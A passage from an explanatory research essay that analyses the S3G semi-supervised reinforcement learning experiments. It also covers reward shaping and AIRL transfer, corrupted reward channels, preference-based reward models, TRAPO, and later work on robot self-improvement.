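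On the obstacle task, S3G and the oracle made similar numbers of attempts in $U$, 300 and 250, so extra practice there is unlikely to explain the 43-point difference between them. But S3G had also learned from 250 attempts at the easier version of the task. Finn and colleagues say the oracle had the true reward in both kinds of MDP, but a note to their sample counts places its labeled samples in $U$. If the note is right, $\pi_{RL}$ and the oracle learned from the same reward in the same number of attempts, but $\pi_{RL}$ practiced with the low obstacle and the oracle with the high one. $\pi_{RL}$ succeeded 65% of the time and the oracle 36%. The true reward was evidently adequate for learning to get around a low obstacle, and it might have been adequate for the high one too if the oracle had been able to start with the low one and work up.

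The half-cheetah experiment comes closest to that comparison, because its oracle started from $\pi_{RL}$. The oracle beat S3G by 86% to 79%, with fewer than half as many attempts in $U$. This fits the idea that the oracle lost elsewhere because it didn't start from $\pi_{RL}$, although the half-cheetah task differs from the obstacle task in many other ways.

A head start can't be the whole explanation either. Reward regression used the same numbers of samples as S3G on the obstacle task, including the 250 with the low obstacle, and succeeded only 29% of the time. Any benefit S3G got from its earlier experience therefore came from how it learned from the demonstrations. The shaping explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. One could test it by training two new policies in $U$ from the same starting point and for the same number of attempts, one on the true reward and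 one on S3G's finished reward. Even that test might understate S3G's benefit, because a finished reward can work poorly for training a new policy, as it did in the almond-pouring task.

### Does clearing the high wall take care of the low one?

On the obstacle and half-cheetah tasks, $L$ and $U$ each contain a single MDP, and the one in $U$ is harder. A path wide enough to get around an obstacle of height 0.5 should also get around one of height 0.2, and a jump that clears a 0.5-meter wall should clear a lower one in the same place. This is an inference from the task design, and Finn and colleagues do not report testing it separately. If it is right, a policy could do well across the whole range of heights with one fixed behavior that suits the hardest case. It would not need to adjust to each height, and it could hardly do so in advance because it does not observe the height.

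The unlabeled practice still helped on these tasks. S3G had to learn to clear an obstacle 2.5 times as high as the one in its demonstrations, without any reward to confirm success. But that is closer to learning one harder skill than to learning to cope with variety, which a robot would need to do as it moved between buildings.

This objection applies less to the reacher tasks. A torque that moves a seven-tonne arm would throw a very light one far past its target, so the policy has to respond to how the arm moves. With a moving target, no fixed motion can work. S3G's scores were highest on these two tasks, which is evidence in its favor.

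### How strong is the evidence?

For the three tasks without vision, the results are averages over just three random seeds, meaning three training runs that differ only in chance factors such as the network's initial weights. One complete failure can therefore lower the average by 33 points. The oracle's 36% on the obstacle task could equally come from one successful run and two failures or from three mediocre runs, and the published averages don't show which. With so few runs, differences such as S3G's 6 points over regression on the half-cheetah are too small to mean much, but the 50-point difference on the obstacle task is harder to attribute to chance.

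S3G came out ahead on all four tasks, which is some reassurance. If S3G and the RL policy were equally good, this would happen about one time in 16. But Finn and colleagues designed both the algorithm and the tasks, so the tasks are not a random sample. They also built the regression baseline themselves, as they had no earlier algorithm for this exact problem to compare against. They made it a fair match in architecture and almost always in samples, but it is a basic version and not the best one could do by predicting rewards directly. For instance, Amodei and colleagues had suggested giving estimated rewards less weight than observed ones.

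Each task also has only one pairing of $L$ and $U$. Finn and colleagues plot how success changes with obstacle height or arm mass at test time, but they keep the training conditions the same. The experiments therefore don't show how much $U$ can differ from $L$ before the inferred reward stops working. The reward still worked when the obstacle height was 0.2 in $L$ and 0.5 in $U$, but it is unknown whether it would have worked with 1.0 in $U$, or whether labeling several heights instead of one would have allowed a larger difference.

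All the experiments ran in simulation, and the simulator supplied an exact reward on every step in $L$. $\pi_{RL}$ therefore learned from a perfect signal, which a human supervisor or a camera-based sensor would not provide. Finn and colleagues think that applying S3G to a physical robot is "likely feasible", since similar methods had already worked on real robots and needed only hundreds of trials. The half-cheetah needed 2,000 attempts in total, which would take about 33 hours of continuous operation if each attempt, including the return to the starting position, took one minute.

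The simulator also made it possible to measure success in $U$, because it provided the positions of the target and the wall throughout. With a real robot in a setting without a reward, the designers would have to judge the policy by the inferred reward alone, which can keep rising while the policy gets worse at the task.

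## When can an inferred reward be trusted in a new setting?

A reward that explains an agent's behavior in one setting can lead to the wrong behavior in another. In inverse reinforcement learning, many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, but they can lead to different behaviors when the same actions have different effects. In three of the four S3G tasks, actions have different effects in $U$. A heavier arm turns less under the same torque, and a taller obstacle or wall blocks movements that a lower one allows.

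### How shaping can mislead

The safe bonuses that Ng and colleagues identified are one source of this ambiguity. Adding such a bonus to the true reward $r$ gives a shaped reward, $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with the same optimal policy, so we can't tell from an optimal agent's demonstrations which $\Phi$, if any, the inferred reward contains. This matters when the dynamics change, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu and Levine also co-wrote the S3G paper). In a predictable environment, the state $s$ and the action $a$ determine the next state $s'$, so a reward network that takes only $s$ and $a$ as input can represent a bonus for arriving in $s'$ as a bonus for taking $a$. If $a$ leads to a different state in a new environment, the network still gives the bonus for taking $a$.

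Suppose a robot stands at a junction in a building, where left leads to the goal and right leads to a dead end. After the turn, one more step ends the episode. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 10 for turning left, followed by $1 - 10 = -9$ at the goal. In a second building, left leads to the dead end and right leads to the goal, but the learned reward for turning left is still 10.

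| Choice | True total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| First building, left (goal) | 1 | 1 |
| First building, right (dead end) | 0 | 0 |
| Second building, left (dead end) | 0 | 10 |
| Second building, right (goal) | 1 | −9 |

The two rewards agree exactly in the first building, so testing there would not expose the problem. In the second building, a policy trained on the shaped reward goes to the dead end and receives more reward there than it could have received anywhere in the first.

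### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of possible dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state. The first is that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it also depends only on the state and has the same optimal policy as the true reward in the training environment. The second is that any reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

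The guarantee requires every state in the training environment to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The proof starts from the fact that the learned and true rewards can differ only by a shaping term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$ for some function $f$. Since neither reward depends on the action, this term can't either, so all the states that can follow $s$ must have the same value of $f$. Because all states are linked, $f$ is constant across the environment, and the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant.

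Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a network to judge whether a single step came from the demonstrations or from the current policy $\pi$. The estimated probability that it came from the demonstrations is

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ lets the network represent the shaping separately. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, an optimally trained $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

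Fu and colleagues tested transfer by using the learned rewards to train new policies in changed environments. In small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only reward still produced optimal behavior after they replaced the transition probabilities. A reward that also depended on the action produced results only slightly better than random. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. The other rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

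The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. Trained on the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. With a policy copied from the healthy ant by a standard imitation method, it scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. But a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was much less effective than the true one.

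A reward that depends only on states can't express a preference about actions, such as a penalty for large motor commands. When Fu and colleagues trained and tested a half-cheetah in the same environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

These results don't carry over directly to S3G. Finn and colleagues write the inferred reward as a function of both state and action, so the first theorem does not apply to it. Fu and colleagues also tested a method much closer to S3G, an adversarial version of guided cost learning that compares whole trajectories. It scored −44.8 on the disabled ant, and −43.4 with a state-only reward. But it had already done poorly in the original environment, so we can't conclude much about transfer from its failure. S3G also never has to train a new policy on a finished reward, which is the most demanding form of the test.

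### Success, or signs of the laboratory?

In S3G, the demonstrations and the policy's attempts come from different settings, whereas in AIRL they come from the same environment during training. The S3G reward might therefore come to favor signs that a trajectory took place in $L$ instead of good behavior. This concern is based on how the update works, and Finn and colleagues do not report a test of it.

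Some signs that a trajectory comes from $L$ would be harmless in themselves. In the vision task, a target outside the original area shows that the trajectory comes from $U$. The policy can't move the target, so a bonus for familiar target positions would add the same amount to every attempt in a given setting and wouldn't change which attempt is best.

Signs of whether a sample came from $L$ or $U$ are more worrying when the policy can control them. The half-cheetah's demonstrations only need to clear a 0.2-meter wall, so very high jumps may be rare in them. A penalty for high jumps could then help separate the demonstrations from the attempts in $U$, but it would also discourage the jumps needed to clear the 0.5-meter wall. Similarly, the heaviest arms in the reacher task occur only in $U$, so fast movement might become a sign of $L$.

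Even a harmless sign could slow learning. Suppose half the pool consists of demonstrations and half of attempts from $U$, all equally likely under the policies that produced them. If the reward network has learned only a bonus of 3 for being in $L$, each demonstration has about 20 times the weight of an attempt from $U$. The attempts from $U$ then have less than 5% of the total weight, so the network learns little from the differences between the good and bad ones.

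Two points support S3G. The algorithm keeps updating the reward on experience from $U$. Its success rate was also 14 to 23 percentage points higher than that of $\pi_{RL}$, which would be surprising if the reward had mainly learned to recognize $L$.

The success rates are stronger evidence for the inferred reward than the updating is. Updating corrects the reward when it overrates a failure, but it may not remove a preference for signs of $L$, because those signs would still distinguish the demonstrations from new attempts in $U$. The tasks also offered few such signs. The robot couldn't observe the height of the obstacle or wall or the mass of the arm, whereas a robot with a camera could easily tell a laboratory from a kitchen by the floor or the lighting. A possible safeguard is to run $\pi_\theta$ in $L$ as well and add those attempts to the pool, so that being in $L$ would no longer identify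 a demonstration.

### What reliable labels can guarantee

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies what an agent can learn when some of the rewards it observes are wrong. If there are no restrictions on the errors, it can learn almost nothing. For every possible world, there is a mirror image in which each reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the errors change to produce the same observations. An agent can't tell the two apart, and doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The paper proves that any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

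Limiting the number of errors doesn't necessarily help. The paper describes cases where an ordinary reinforcement learning agent loses nearly all the reward it could have obtained, even if only two states give false readings. With 100 states that might be faulty, its long-run loss can be 99% of the maximum possible reward. An agent that knows errors are possible and tries to maximize the true reward can do equally badly, because it has no way to find out which states are faulty.

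Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can avoid this result. For example, a robot can return to the lab, where the reward channel is reliable, to get evaluations of the states it encountered elsewhere. If the agent can observe every state's reward from such a safe state, it can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time, and its average loss per step approaches zero. The proof also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent can reach every state from any other.

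S3G meets one of these assumptions, because its rewards in $L$ are correct, at least in the experiments, where the simulator calculated them. But those rewards cover only what happens in $L$. The guarantee does not apply, because no safe state gives the reward of a state that occurs only in $U$.

### Labeling the new experience

An obvious remedy is to have people judge recordings from the new settings. The approach that spread most widely works roughly this way. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips of an agent's behavior, and similar models later became a standard part of training chatbots. The usual model of these choices is

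$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

This has the same exponential form as the model behind S3G, but the partition function has only two terms, so it needn't be estimated by sampling. More importantly, people can compare clips from any setting they can judge, so the evidence about the reward doesn't have to come from $L$.

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, studied how few labels a reward model needs. They used about 8,000 recorded episodes per task of a simulated robot arm, on tasks such as stacking a banana or inserting an object. Only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task had a label on each time step. Their simplest semi-supervised method treated all the unlabeled steps as failures, although some were successes. Its policies still performed close to those trained on the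 true reward, and much better than using the labeled episodes alone. Giving this method eight times as many labels made little difference.

Like S3G, the method contrasts good examples with unlabeled ones, but here both come from the same collection of recordings, so the reward model cannot separate them by detecting a laboratory setting. The paper does not cite S3G.

Whether the inferred reward was good enough also depended on the learning algorithm. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same kind of reward model to two algorithms that learn from recorded data. One still did well on all four tasks. The other had achieved reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but learned nothing useful with the inferred one. They suggest that the first was more robust because it imitates recorded actions and uses the rewards only to weight them. A policy that stays close to recorded behavior has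 fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the reward.

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* estimates the missing rewards and subtracts a margin that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate, so unfamiliar actions look worse unless there is good evidence for them. The method was motivated by deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where an implanted device records neural signals every second but a measurement of slowed movement arrives only every two minutes. The researchers built a simulation from one patient's data, with 160 labeled observations and 19,200 unlabeled ones. Rewards were negative, so scores closer to zero were better. The method averaged −1,124 over 200 repetitions, compared with −1,166 without the margin and −1,198 using only the labeled data.

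The paper's guarantee requires the labeled data to cover the states and actions that the best policy would produce. This assumption is plausible when the labels come at regular intervals from a single patient, but it fails for S3G whenever success in $U$ requires something that never happens in $L$, such as a higher jump. The paper doesn't cite S3G either.

In *TRAPO*, a more recent paper that does cite S3G, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, only some of which came with answers. For each of the others, the model produced several solutions, and the most common answer was treated as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model more confident in the mistake. TRAPO therefore tracks how often the model's solutions agree with the assigned answer as training proceeds, and uses an unlabeled problem only if this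 record resembles the records of problems with known answers.

With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled problems, TRAPO averaged 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for training on the 1,000 labeled problems alone. Adding majority voting on the unlabeled problems gave 39.2%, so the selection accounted for the gain. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems, TRAPO averaged 45.6%, about the same as the 45.5% from training on 45,000 labeled problems. According to the abstract, TRAPO beat the fully labeled version on every benchmark, but in the paper's results it was slightly behind on two of them.

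In an experiment that comes closer to the gap between $L$ and $U$, Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labeled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabeled problems from other subjects. TRAPO averaged 56.9% on three non-mathematical benchmarks, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 problems were labeled. Although the paper refers to S3G, TRAPO has little in common with it. Unlike S3G, TRAPO keeps using the known answers throughout training and discards unlabeled problems that look unreliable.

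### Robots after deployment

Robots that can't measure their own success are still a problem. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) argues that without a way to judge outcomes, recordings from deployed robots are hard to learn from, since "a failure is just a failed video".

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) comes closest to what Finn and colleagues wanted, because the robot practices without a measured reward. A model predicts how many steps remain until the goal, and the robot earns reward for reducing that number. Unlike S3G's reward network, this model stays fixed while the policy improves. This prevents it from learning to penalize signs of the new setting, but also means that its errors there go uncorrected.

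Other systems reintroduce some human judgment or measured outcomes. In *SARM2* (2026), people annotate one batch of 50 to 100 attempts by the robot's first policy. These annotations adapt a pretrained reward model to the robot's own behavior, including its failures, before the model guides further practice. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learns a reward from the robot's own attempts and updates it alongside the policy, as S3G does, but it requires a success or failure label for each attempt. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses no reward. People correct the robot occasionally, and later versions of its policy propose better actions for situations that earlier versions encountered. The system accepts a proposal only if successive versions agree on it.

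Robots do not always keep improving with more unsupervised practice. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which adding data that robots had collected on their own improved performance modestly. The gains leveled off, and performance sometimes got worse over two to four rounds of collection.
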